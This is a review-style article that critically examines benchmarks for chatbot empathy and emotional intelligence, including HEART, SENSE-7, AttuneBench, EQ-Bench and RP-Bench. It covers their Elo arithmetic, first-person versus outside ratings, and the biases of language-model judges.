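Agreement with the models fell to 61.3% when the five people judging a pair had no clear consensus. In these cases, the models tended to favour warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

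Iyer and colleagues report that people kept an advantage with hostile partners because they were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, while the models repeated their reassurance. Leading models that had beaten the human replies in ordinary conversations only tied with them in the hostile ones. But with 20 conversations, an even split has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and Iyer and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

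### Which people the models beat

The twelve writers were a mix of crowd workers and clinicians, in proportions that Iyer and colleagues don't give. Because they were not a panel of professional counsellors, HEART can't show that a chatbot comforts people better than a trained therapist does. The paper's discussion section describes expert supporters as better at reading a situation, but the paper doesn't report results for experts separately.

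The ranking includes two sets of human replies. "Best Human", the top-scoring of three new replies to each conversation, rates 1510.0. The supporters' original replies from ESConv come last, at 1343.1, below all sixteen models. With a gap of 167 points, the best new reply would be expected to beat the original about 72% of the time. Eight models rate above Best Human and eight below, and the models' average rating is 1509, so the typical model is level with the best of three human replies.

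Even the Best Human row is uncertain, because the methods section calls the same top-scoring replies "Average Human". If the votes used to choose the best reply also counted toward its rating, the rating partly reflects luck, since a reply that happened to get generous judges was more likely to be chosen.

Iyer and colleagues think the models' advantage comes from consistency. They used a language model to label each reply with any of 15 support strategies, such as reframing a negative thought, and found that people spread their replies more evenly across the strategies, while the models relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. But the human replies came from a dozen writers, who would look more varied as a group even if each always wrote in the same way.

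### Ratings that don't match the win rates

The HEART leaderboard lists an Elo rating and an overall win rate for each of its 18 entries. GPT-5 leads with 1611.8, which is 268.7 points above the original ESConv replies. On the standard scale, which Iyer and colleagues use, this predicts that GPT-5 wins 82% of its comparisons with those replies and fewer against everyone else. Yet its listed win rate is 85.9%. Averaging the predictions over all 17 opponents gives a much lower figure:

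| Entry | Elo rating | Win rate the ratings predict | Listed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1611.8 | 66% | 85.9% |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1604.0 | 65% | 80.1% |
| Best Human | 1510.0 | 51% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1384.6 | 34% | 13.8% |
| Original ESConv replies | 1343.1 | 28% | 11.2% |

The ratings are squeezed towards the middle. An uneven schedule can't explain this, because under these ratings GPT-5 would win less than 85.9% of the time even against only the weakest entry. The schedule also seems to have been even, since the 18 listed win rates average 50.0%, as they must when every entry appears equally often.

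Different judges are a more likely cause. Iyer and colleagues state that the win rates come from the language-model judges, but their accounts of the Elo ratings conflict. The formula in the methods section uses "pairwise preferences" without specifying whose. The section's diagram shows eight human judges who used the HEART dimensions, while its text describes language-model judges and 15 human raters who never saw those dimensions. Another passage describes the leaderboard as a "model-based evaluation". Human votes probably went into the ratings, but the methods section doesn't establish whether the language models' votes did too.

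The mismatch makes sense if the ratings do rest on human votes. Human raters could declare ties and disagreed with each other more than the language models did, so their votes would be closer to 50–50 and the ratings closer together.

The way the researchers counted votes could also have compressed the ratings. They weighted each vote from 1 to 5 by the strength of the win. If they turned narrow wins into partial wins, as Kargi and Salinas do, the gaps would shrink. Counting strong wins more heavily would not explain the small gaps on its own, because GPT-5's losses would have to be about three times as decisive as its wins. A third possibility is that the fitting software stopped before the gaps had grown to their full size.

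Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher rating than Gemini 3 Pro Preview (1477.7 against 1471.0) but a lower win rate (39.5% against 45.2%). When every entry plays equally often, a Bradley–Terry model always ranks entries in order of win rate, so the rating and win-rate columns can't come from the same votes counted in the same way.

The entries are in a similar order in both columns, so the mismatch mainly affects the size of the gaps between ratings. By the published ratings, judges would prefer GPT-5 to Best Human about 64% of the time. The gaps would have to be about three and a half times as large to produce GPT-5's listed win rate, and judges would then prefer GPT-5 to Best Human almost 90% of the time.

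### The company behind the second-placed model

Polaris 4.0, which ranked second, is made by Hippocratic AI, a developer of voice agents that phone patients. *Do Language Models Offer Support the Way Humans Do?* (2025), a one-page early version of the HEART paper, lists two of its six authors as affiliated with the company and the others with Stanford, the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin. Judges didn't know which system had written a reply, and the language-model judges didn't judge models from their own families. These precautions help protect individual votes from bias, but the authors still chose the dimensions and the instructions to the models.

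Polaris is only 7.8 points behind GPT-5, a gap too small to show which is better. If the 42,000 comparisons were spread evenly, each entry took part in about 4,700. Iyer and colleagues' formula for the standard error then gives each rating a margin of about 5 points, which is too small. The formula treats each vote as carrying one unit of information, but a vote carries at most a quarter of that, when the two systems are equal. The margin is therefore at least 10 points.

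On individual dimensions, Polaris has the highest win rates for human alignment, empathic responsiveness and resonance, while GPT-5 leads on attunement and task-following. Iyer and colleagues also emphasize that Polaris is faster, beginning a reply after about 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.7 for GPT-5 and nearly 14 for GPT-o3. Speed matters on the phone, but it did not affect the votes of HEART's judges, who only read text.

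In their ethics section, Iyer and colleagues recommend against using HEART scores in marketing claims without documenting the test conditions and the human baseline. The company's later use of the scores falls short of this. In *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) reprint Polaris's five win rates in their main results table. The table has no human row, and its only competitor is GPT-4o, which is eleventh on the HEART leaderboard. They explain that GPT-4o is a common default for voice agents, and they plot other models elsewhere. They also rename all five dimensions. Three of the new names are close to the originals, but resonance becomes "Likeability & Engagement", and attunement, which involves remembering a patient's details, becomes "Emotional De-escalation", which is a different skill.

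According to Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0*, the company evaluates the next version of Polaris with a single language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chooses the more empathic reply in each pair after being calibrated against human raters. An average test has about 160 samples, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Iyer and colleagues accept the objection that judges may prefer a reply that does no good. They write that a slightly awkward human message that states a hard truth might help more than a smooth one. HEART measures how empathetic a reply sounds to an evaluator, and as a next step they propose studying how supported people feel afterwards.

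### Ranking spoken dialogue in two ways

Du and colleagues ranked spoken dialogue systems on the same test, MTalk-Bench, both by votes and by scores. The test uses conversations of several turns, and each item targets one of three kinds of ability: understanding and reasoning about the words, handling tone and emotion in the voice, or noticing background sounds such as an alarm. The researchers included ten speech-to-speech systems and recorded human replies.

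In the arena, listeners heard the user's side of the conversation and two anonymous replies, then picked the reply that better showed the ability being tested. The 213 listeners made 1,912 comparisons, of which 1,602 remained after quality checks. Each system's overall score was the average of its Elo ratings for the three kinds of ability, with every rating starting at 1000 and a K-factor of 4.

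For the rubric scores, listeners checked one reply at a time against seven to nine yes-or-no criteria. Some, such as correct grammar, apply to every reply, and others apply to one kind of ability. A language model wrote further criteria for each conversation, and trained annotators revised them. Every criterion counts equally, so a reply that meets six of eight scores 75, and a reply that ignores the alarm loses as many points as one with a grammatical mistake.

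| Entry | Arena rating | Arena rank | Rubric score | Rubric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-Chat | 1049 | 1 | 71.9 | 3 |
| Doubao | 1037 | 2 | 73.7 | 2 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 1034 | 3 | 71.8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1030 | 4 | 77.4 | 1 |
| Human replies | 1006 | 5 | 63.0 | 7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1001 | 6 | 70.8 | 5 |
| VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla | 993 | 7 | 68.7 | 6 |

The four weakest systems are in the same order by rubric and by votes, and the rank correlation across all eleven entries is 0.91. Du and colleagues reasonably call the two methods consistent. The correlation is only about 0.67 for background sounds, where GLM-4-Voice is second by rubric and seventh by votes, while Qwen-Omni-Turbo is fifth by rubric and first by votes.

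GPT-4o Realtime has a clear lead on the rubric but is fourth in the arena. It may meet more of the requirements while listeners prefer other replies, but the order of the top four in the arena may also be due to chance. Each entry had only about 97 votes per kind of ability, so chance could put two equally good systems about 24 points apart, and the top four are within 19 points of each other.

Du and colleagues chose the small K to limit the influence of careless votes, but it makes the arena gaps harder to interpret. In a pool of eleven, a system needs about 110 votes to get halfway from 1000 to its settled rating. If each vote counted once, the published gaps are only about half their eventual size. The 111 points between the first and last entries correspond to a 65% win rate, and a gap twice as large would correspond to 78%.

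The human replies do better in votes than in rubric scores. A language model wrote many of the criteria, so they may favour the thorough answers that such models tend to give, but the study doesn't test this. When Du and colleagues removed criteria at random, the new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the original. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a few criteria, but this check can't reveal a bias that most of them share.

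They consider only large differences reliable under either method and advise readers not to make much of small ones. They also observe that extra comparisons did little to separate closely matched systems, as one would expect from the arithmetic of Elo margins.

### What three listeners per pair can settle

Most papers on new speech systems have much smaller tests. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Script to Drama*, built a system that performs written scenes with several speakers. Five people compared it with seven rivals and with a reduced version that corrects single lines but never reviews the whole scene. Each comparison used 30 pairs of clips, and each clip was under a minute long with at least three speakers. Three raters judged each pair, heard the two versions in random order and could declare a tie.

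| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses | Share won, human raters | Share won, Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs-Audio v3 | 79 | 7 | 4 | 88% | 70% |
| Any2Speech | 75 | 4 | 11 | 83% | 72% |
| Fish Audio S2 | 70 | 8 | 13 | 77% | 75% |
| VibeVoice-1.5B | 69 | 9 | 12 | 77% | 74% |
| SoulX-Podcast | 63 | 12 | 15 | 70% | 81% |
| VibeVoice-7B | 55 | 18 | 17 | 61% | 61% |
| VoxCPM2 | 52 | 15 | 23 | 58% | 65% |
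| Reduced version | 73 | 11 | 6 | 81% | 86% |

The Fish Audio row adds up to 91 judgements instead of 90, but one vote hardly changes the result.

Three raters provide little evidence about a single pair of clips. If 60% of all listeners would prefer one clip, the majority of three random listeners picks it only 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one listener. Pooling the 30 pairs gives stronger evidence. Against VoxCPM2, the closest rival, the new system won 66% of the judgements, counting ties as half. Treating the 90 judgements as independent gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way. But three people who hear the same two clips will often react to the same flaw. If they always agreed, the 90 judgements would provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would be about 51% to 81%.

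The new system still leads every rival under this pessimistic assumption, at least for these five raters. The test can't show whether other listeners would share their preferences. It also can't reliably rank the rivals against one another, because no rater compared them directly and the gap between VibeVoice-7B and VoxCPM2 is far too small to trust.

Xia and colleagues present the human test as a complement to votes by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and report that the overall trend is consistent. Both favour the new system against every opponent, but they rank the seven rivals differently, with a rank correlation of only about 0.3. Gemini's votes also deserve less weight because the new system uses the same model to review its scenes, and so has already fixed many of the problems Gemini would mark down. In reply to doubts about this automatic reviewer, Xia and colleagues had people check a sample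 of the problems it had flagged, and the checkers confirmed 359 of 401. That check covers false alarms but not problems that Gemini missed.

The researchers could have learned more from the same amount of listening by giving each of ninety different pairs to one rater. This would have tested the system on three times as many scenes, and no two votes would have depended on the same clips. They could still have measured agreement by having all the raters judge a few of the pairs.

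## Asking the person who had the conversation

The people who voted in HEART read about somebody else's trouble and chose the reply they liked better, but nobody asked the person in distress. Some researchers think this makes every such vote a guess, so they collect ratings from the person who had the conversation instead.

### The argument for first-person ratings

An outside reader has to guess what the person felt and what kind of reply they wanted. Readers who learn that a woman's father has cancer may assume she is frightened, when she may be furious with her brother for never visiting. *Introducing AttuneBench*, the company Pareto's announcement of a new test for chatbots, calls emotional intelligence "private knowledge" because only the participant knows what they felt and wanted.

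Readers are bad at guessing writers' feelings. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from the 123 people who wrote them. The writers labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", and six strangers labelled each post from the same list. The researchers scored the match with F1, which is 1 if the readers find all the writer's labels and add no wrong ones. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Five language models voting together scored 0.40.

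These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The list of emotions is long, and a reader who picks "sadness" when the writer picked "grief" gets no credit. Some posts were nearly a year old, so the writers may have misremembered how they felt. Still, an F1 of 0.3 is a poor basis for deciding whether a reply suited someone's feelings.

Psychotherapy researchers have long distinguished the empathy a therapist feels, the empathy an observer hears and the empathy a client receives. Carl Rogers proposed in 1957 that the client's perception predicts whether therapy works. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) pooled results from 3,599 clients. Clients' ratings of their therapist's empathy correlated on average at 0.32 with the outcome of therapy, compared with 0.25 for observers' ratings and 0.20 for therapists' ratings of themselves. The difference between clients and observers is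 not statistically significant, so it supports Rogers only weakly.

Even someone who took part in a conversation can misjudge how empathetic the other person found it. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020) asked 41 women with incurable breast cancer and their oncologists to rate the doctor's empathy in the same consultation from 0 to 100. The patients gave an average of 85, while the doctors gave themselves 62. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12). Patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious and distressed afterwards, but the doctors' ratings were not linked to how patients felt. However, the patients supplied both the empathy ratings and the outcomes, and a contented patient may rate everything favourably.

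### Rating every reply

In *SENSE-7*, 109 employees of a large technology company had 695 conversations with a chatbot about their own problems over about four weeks. About 30% of the conversations were about personal issues. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, randomly assigned each person to one of four chatbots without saying which. After each conversation, participants rated every reply from "very poor" (1) to "very good" (5), once overall and once for each of seven elements of empathy. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply. Then they rated the whole conversation.

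| Element | What the participant judges | A reply that failed, according to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Does it recognise my feelings? | Seven productivity tips for someone worried about too many projects |
| Cognitive understanding | Does it understand my point of view and goals? | General advice for someone who asked for a detailed training plan |
| Response appropriateness | Does it adapt to me, and know when to advise? | The same solution again for someone who kept describing their feelings about their boss |
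| Prosocial expression | Does it show concern and a wish to help? | "I'm unable to provide the help that you need", to someone suing their own sister |
| Interest | Is it curious about my experience? | Five solutions to a conflict with a friend, and no questions |
| Contextual understanding | Does it consider my particular circumstances? | Generic suggestions for someone describing sadness and possible depression |
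| Relational continuity | Does it remember and use what I said before? | A second five-paragraph email for someone who had asked for a short blurb |

The seven elements mostly capture one impression. For replies that participants rated on all seven, Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, and only 8.4% were poor on one element and good on another. Those mixed replies are useful to a developer, but small differences between the element scores are not.

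Participants thought empathy was relevant to only 46% of the 6,997 replies. Outside judges who had to score every reply would rate the empathy of thousands of replies for which participants thought it was irrelevant.

Some complaints depended on wishes that the participant had never typed. One person who wanted to adopt a firmer but kind leadership style opened with "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot took this to be about adopting a child. The same person marked replies down for not including videos they had never asked for. An outside judge would probably have found nothing wrong with those replies.

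The researchers tested whether GPT-4o could predict the participants' average ratings from the full conversations and the definitions of the seven elements. Its predictions matched the ratings, to the nearest point, 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "very good". They were within one point 96% of the time, compared with 97% for always guessing "good". Constant guesses did this well because 604 of the 672 conversations in this test averaged "good" or "very good". The model ranked the conversations somewhat better than chance, with a rank correlation of 0.37.

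Judgements also varied by person. The chatbot, the topic, the participant's mood, many personal traits and whether the participant had rated any reply as poor together accounted for 29% of the variation in overall ratings. Giving each participant their own baseline raised this to 50%. The extra 21 percentage points could mean people want different things from a chatbot, or that some are generous raters like Ana and others are strict like Ben. The study can't separate these explanations, because each person used only one chatbot.

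### One poor reply

Conversations in which the participant rated at least one reply "poor" or "very poor" scored 0.66 points lower overall than those without such a rating, after the researchers allowed for the other factors. That difference is nearly twice the 0.35-point gain from instructing GPT-4 to be more empathic. Participants who gave such a rating were also less willing to use the chatbot again, particularly those aged 26 to 55.

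This doesn't prove that the bad reply caused the drop. Nobody inserted bad replies at random, and a chatbot that is unhelpful throughout will produce more of them. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer (11.7 turns on average, compared with 9.5), which gave more chances for something to go wrong. And participants rated the replies after the conversation ended, so a disappointed person may have marked individual replies harshly. Even so, an average over all replies would hide the pattern.

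### How AttuneBench works

*SENSE-7* records how people rated the replies they received. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, also asked people what they would have preferred. Eleven adults in the United States, all native English speakers, had 200 conversations with chatbots. Each conversation went as follows:

1. The participant rates their mood on 20 words, such as "proud" and "nervous", from 1 to 7. The software picks one of 50 topics, such as debt or siblings, and connects them to one of eight chatbots without naming it.
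2. They talk for at least five exchanges. Whenever their mood shifts, they can tag the moment with one of the 20 words and its intensity.
3. They rate their mood again and answer questions about the whole conversation, such as whether they wanted to vent or to make a decision.
4. For each reply, they answer at least ten yes-or-no questions from a pool of 36, such as "Did the model ask a follow-up question?" They answer each one twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they wanted.
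5. The chatbot receives these preferences and writes a second reply. The participant then writes their own ideal reply, and may borrow from the other two but not copy them.
6. The participant compares the three replies in pairs and chooses the better one each time.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat for every reply in the conversation. If the woman with the sick father had received the sympathy-card reply, she could have recorded that it acknowledged her feelings but asked no question, and that she wanted one.

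The researchers then tested 11 newer models, none of which had talked to the participants. Each model read the conversations one turn at a time and predicted the participant's answers, including which of the three replies the participant preferred. AttuneBench therefore measures how well a model understands a person, not how its own replies made anyone feel. The models also drafted replies, but another language model, Mistral Large, scored them, and those scores don't count towards the total.

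Psychotherapy researchers call this kind of ability empathic accuracy, and it has predicted the outcome of therapy poorly. In the review by Elliott and colleagues, the correlation between the two was 0.08, based on only five results. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updated the review with 82 samples of clients and again found that clients', observers' and therapists' ratings of empathy all predicted outcomes better than accuracy did. In the earlier review, though, therapists had typically guessed how clients would describe their own personality or symptoms, which is a cruder test than predicting which reply someone wants.

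### What the models could predict

| Model | Preferred reply (chance: 50%) | Rank agreement (−1 to 1) | Preferred behaviour | Composite (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.6% | 0.34 | 76.7% | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.7% | 0.30 | 77.4% | 54.3 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 59.8% | 0.21 | 79.7% | 53.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.12 | 80.2% | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 0.02 | 82.1% | 53.7 |
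| Mistral Large | 51.7% | 0.03 | 82.7% | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.2% | −0.03 | 79.1% | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.3% | −0.02 | 81.8% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | −0.14 | 79.9% | 50.2 |
| Grok 4 | 46.1% | −0.13 | 77.9% | 50.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45.0% | −0.13 | 81.7% | 52.2 |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly predicted the participant's choice between two replies 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

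The rank agreement is Kendall's tau, a correlation between the model's order of the three replies and the participant's, so a model that guesses averages 0. Five of the 11 models had a negative average. Three of them tended slightly toward the reverse of the participants' order, but Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were so close to 0 that they did about as well as guessing. Pareto describes all five as ranking replies in the opposite direction from people, which is misleading for those two.

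The design may partly explain this. One of the three replies is the participant's own writing, which they probably liked best, so a model that prefers polished chatbot prose would score below 50% however well it understood the person. When Lubrano and colleagues compared each model's draft with the participant's ideal reply, ten of the 11 models favoured their own draft. The exception was Opus 4.6, which came second at predicting preferences.

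The composite scores run only from 50.1 to 54.3, mainly because of how the researchers combine the parts. Predicting the preferred reply makes up about 16% of the composite, so the gap of nearly 20 percentage points between Opus 4.7 and Qwen on that task changes the composite by only 3.2 points. Most of the rest of the composite comes from tasks on which the models scored about the same. The researchers sort the models by composite on AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* but advise readers to look at the separate scores.

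Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the skills are largely independent. Opus 4.7 was best at picking the preferred reply and worst at predicting which behaviours people wanted, while Mistral Large was best at predicting those behaviours and close to chance at picking the reply. Across all 2,200 model-conversation pairs, the correlation between the two tasks was −0.10. But noisy measurements also produce low correlations, even between related skills. Ten of the 11 models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on naming the participant's emotions, so their order on that task is mostly luck. The evidence justifies rejecting a single score for emotional intelligence, but it doesn't show that the skills are unrelated.

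Every model was better at predicting what the participant thought a reply had done than what they had wanted it to do, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. This directly supports the case for first-person ratings, since what a participant wanted often isn't visible in the text, while what they thought the reply did is at least partly visible.

### Three human readers

To interpret the models' scores, we need to know how well people do. In a pilot, three people read seven of the conversations and made the same predictions. They picked the preferred reply 50.0%, 63.1% and 72.2% of the time, so one did no better than chance and one beat every model's overall score. On average, two readers agreed on 57.6% of the choices. These results are what we would expect if outside readers were guessing, though with only seven conversations, the differences between the three could easily be luck.

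One reader in the pilot happened to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Asked weeks later to predict the answers, this reader matched 60% of their own earlier choices between replies, slightly less than the 63.6% they matched on strangers' conversations. They also gave a different answer on how well the chatbot had met their needs. This is only one conversation, but it casts doubt on whether participants have stable knowledge of what they wanted. If people typically agree with their own past choices only 60% of the time, a model that scores 64.6% has little room to improve.

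The original answers came straight after the conversation, when the feeling was fresh, while the later ones relied on memory. That is a good reason to ask people immediately, but finding out how much of the original answer was noise would require asking many participants twice.

### Too few people

Three of the 11 participants supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, while one supplied only two and another only three. All 11 were paid members of the annotation team at Pareto, which built the benchmark with Thoughtful Lab. Pareto sells human data to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they decide that outside annotators and language-model judges aren't good enough. The conversations, annotations and code are public, so anyone can recalculate the scores.

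The main result is less fragile than it looks. Opus 4.7 did better than chance for all 11 people, with results from 54.2% to 77.5%, and one of the two Opus models came first for seven of them. If each person counts equally, Opus 4.7 averages 62.7%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Its lead over guessing is real for these participants, but the exact figure depends a lot on who they were. Leaving out the person with 77.5%, who had 37 conversations, lowers the published 64.6% to about 62%.

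### Politeness, mood and effort

Participants may give high marks because they are in a good mood or don't want to be rude. Mood seems to matter little. In *SENSE-7*, negative mood before the conversation had almost no relation to the empathy ratings, and positive mood had a weak one, with a difference of at most 0.3 points between the lowest and highest possible mood scores. Politeness is harder to rule out, since 90% of the conversations were rated "good" or "very good" on average, and the participants already tended to like AI. Asking people to choose between replies, as AttuneBench does, partly addresses this, because even a polite person has to pick one.

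A more serious worry is that participants may not notice empathy at all. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach: one told not to be empathetic, a standard one, and one that responded to distress as health professionals do. Participants switched versions every week for six weeks. The 13 included in the analysis gave the three versions average empathy ratings of 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96, with margins of about 0.8 either way. Yet their intention to follow the coach's advice rose faster with the empathetic version than with the unempathetic one. The researchers conclude that ordinary users' ratings of perceived empathy may not be reliable by themselves.

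Supporters of first-person rating could answer that if users can't tell the versions apart, the versions didn't differ in perceived empathy, regardless of their instructions. The study was also too small to detect a modest difference, because 20 of the 33 people who started it dropped out or gave unusable data. With 109 people, *SENSE-7* did detect one between GPT-4 with and without instructions to be empathic.

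Rating one's own conversation is also hard work. An AttuneBench conversation took 30 to 90 minutes, including annotation, and 162 of the 200 stopped at five or six turns, close to the minimum. Participants earned a bonus for every ten accepted submissions, which may have encouraged short ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about long conversations, in which a chatbot has more chances to forget things or repeat itself. To save participants effort, a language model suggested which yes-or-no questions to answer, and this influenced what they paid attention to.

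### What people disclose, and to whom the results apply

Lubrano and colleagues chose people who were willing to discuss sensitive subjects, but they accept that participants may still have held things back. Some participants described past troubles as if they were happening now. Romantic relationships were the hardest topic for ten of the 11 models, perhaps partly because people were guarded about them. Outside judges face the same problem, because they read conversations that people chose to have on the record. Participants can still be candid in such studies. The *SENSE-7* team withheld 23 conversations from its public dataset because they were too sensitive to anonymise.

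The argument for first-person rating also makes its results hard to generalise. If only the participant knows what they wanted, then the wishes of 11 Americans or 109 technology workers are weak evidence about people in other countries and circumstances. One possible solution is to predict what each new user wants from a profile of them. Lubrano and colleagues tried this on 25 conversations by giving the models each participant's mood beforehand and their answers to questionnaires on personality, well-being and mental health. The composite scores of most models didn't improve, so those questionnaires, at least, don't replace asking users about the replies they received.

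## Using language models as judges

Developers who change a chatbot every week can't wait for participants to annotate their own conversations, so many have a language model score the transcripts instead. According to *RankJudge*, developers also use such judges to score training data and to decide which version of a model to release, so a judge's errors can affect the product as well as the rankings.

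Model judges have strong practical advantages. One scoring pass of EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, costs about $1.50. A model doesn't get tired, applies the same rubric to the last reply as to the first, and can rescore every old transcript if the rubric improves. Using one also spares people from reading thousands of accounts of bereavement and abuse.

Researchers can test a model judge on conversations that people have already rated, comparing its agreement with those people to their agreement with each other. Some judges do well on this test. In HEART, the majority verdict of the model judges matched that of the human raters 78.7% of the time, and Kumar and colleagues found that language models came close to the level of agreement among experts. Human raters also disagree, flatter and misread, so a model judge arguably needs to be only about as good as another human rater.

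### How EQ-Bench works

*EIBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, counts 45 scenarios in EQ-Bench 3, which Samuel Paech published in 2025. In the role plays, the model faces a situation such as a parenting problem, a couple's quarrel or tension at work, and must describe what it and the other people think and feel before it gives its final response. In the analysis tasks, it reads a transcript and explains what is going on between the people. LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page describes most scenarios as three turns written in advance, so the model's replies can't change what the user says next. That may be why *EIBench* doesn't count the test as multi-turn, although EQ-Bench 3's own documentation does.

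The judge, by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, works in two passes. In the rubric pass, it scores each finished scenario on several criteria, and the software converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. In the pairwise pass, it reads two models' transcripts of the same scenario and awards a win, with a margin, on each of eight criteria:

- demonstrated empathy
- practical use of emotional intelligence
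- depth of insight
- social dexterity
- emotional reasoning
- validation or challenge that suits the scene
- fitting the message to its audience
- overall emotional intelligence

EQ-Bench shortens the transcripts before the pairwise comparisons so that a model can't win by writing more. According to its website, it then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, but according to its code repository, it uses TrueSkill, a related method that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. The pairwise comparisons cost $10 to $20 per model and are recommended in the documentation for strong models because their rubric scores are too close together.

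Only one of the eight criteria is mainly about empathy, and another can reward a model for disagreeing with the user. The rating is therefore a poor measure of perceived empathy. The website also shows scores from 0 to 10 for traits such as "warm", "empathy" and "moralising", but these don't affect the rating.

Neither score uses human ratings. The documentation lists the reliance on a single judge as a limitation and doesn't claim to define emotional intelligence. A high rating means that Claude Sonnet 3.7 preferred a model's replies to those of the other models in the pool. For example, LLM Stats lists a rating of 1586 for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a figure from the model's developer, xAI. Ratings from one pool can't be compared with those from a later pool.

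EQ-Bench 4 (2026) replaces the fixed messages with conversations of up to 16 turns between the model and synthetic personas, and uses three judges instead of one.

### Consistent scores that people don't share

Language models can be consistent judges, which supporters often cite, but their scores can still agree only weakly with people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers, and their average scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with LLaMA's scores and 0.340 with Qwen's.

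Repeating an identical prompt mostly measures how much randomness is added when the model picks each word. With the randomness turned off, even a useless judge would give the same answer every time. A more informative test is to change something that shouldn't affect the judgment, such as the order of the replies or the wording of the instructions.

On average, LLaMA also scored the answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen nearly 10 points higher. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would correct the average but not the order of the answers.

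These results are stronger evidence against cheap judges than against language-model judges in general. Both models date from 2024, and they graded answers from GPT-2, a far weaker model, to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, instructions and writing. None of the questions tested empathy. The human ratings are also surprisingly uniform, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. Perhaps many of GPT-2's answers were so plainly wrong that people had little to disagree about, which would make the judges' poor results harder to excuse. Writing is probably the most relevant category, and both judges did badly on it (0.156 and 0.132), although they did much better on factual questions (0.592 and 0.678).

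### When the order of the replies decides

Judges that compare two replies may favour the first or the second because of its position. Suppose a judge compares chatbots X and Y on 100 prompts. It picks X 75 times when X's reply comes first, but 45 times when it comes second. X would therefore look better than Y in a study that always put X first, and worse in one that always put X second. Averaging the two orders gives X a win rate of 60% and cancels the advantage of position.

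The order in which two replies are shown can strongly affect a model judge's choice. RP-Bench, which tests role play in which a chatbot acts as a character in a story, ran 168 model-judged comparisons twice, swapping the two replies the second time. The judge picked a different winner in 64% of them. Choosing at random would change the winner only half the time. A judge that ignored the replies would have to pick the same position about three times in four to reach 64%.

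RP-Bench's developers conclude that the judge must see each pair in both orders. Many evaluators also count a pair as a tie if the two verdicts differ, which is sensible. But swapping the order doesn't make the judge better at telling the replies apart. In this test, only about 60 of the 168 pairs would still have a winner under this rule, and a judge that ignored the replies would have produced about as many.

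### A negative correlation with the public

Visitors to RP-Bench's website chose between pairs of single replies, and the developers turned 1,857 of their votes into ratings. They report rank correlations between −0.31 and −0.07 between these ratings and scores from language-model judges, although one score in their full table has −0.02. They conclude that the community's votes measure something that the judges cannot.

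The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Only 11 systems have both a community rating and a judge's score, so the correlation of −0.14 for the judge's overall score has a confidence interval of about −0.7 to 0.5. The highest and lowest community ratings are also only 62 points apart, while the interval around each one is about 260 points wide. The order of the systems is therefore largely luck, and even a perfect judge could not have matched it reliably.

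The judge also scored whole sessions, while the voters saw single replies. When 116 people voted on complete 12-turn dialogues instead, their ranking of 20 systems correlated with the judge's at +0.495 but was almost unrelated to the ranking from single replies (−0.13). The single-reply voters disagreed with the whole-dialogue voters about as much as they disagreed with the judge, so a system that writes entertaining single replies may not be a good story partner.

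The choice of rubric also affected the rankings. In a second scoring method, the developers had a model start each session at 100 points and deduct points for every flaw. The resulting ranking of the 20 systems correlated at only 0.27 with the ranking from the ordinary 1–5 scores.

### Judges that listen to speech

Some language models accept audio, so developers can ask them to rate a voice. Ayllon and colleagues had seven such models rate synthetic speech that human listeners also rated. The models agreed with people most when the question had a known answer, such as whether the voice pronounced a word correctly for its context or read a number back accurately. They agreed less with them on acoustic quality, acting and voice identity.

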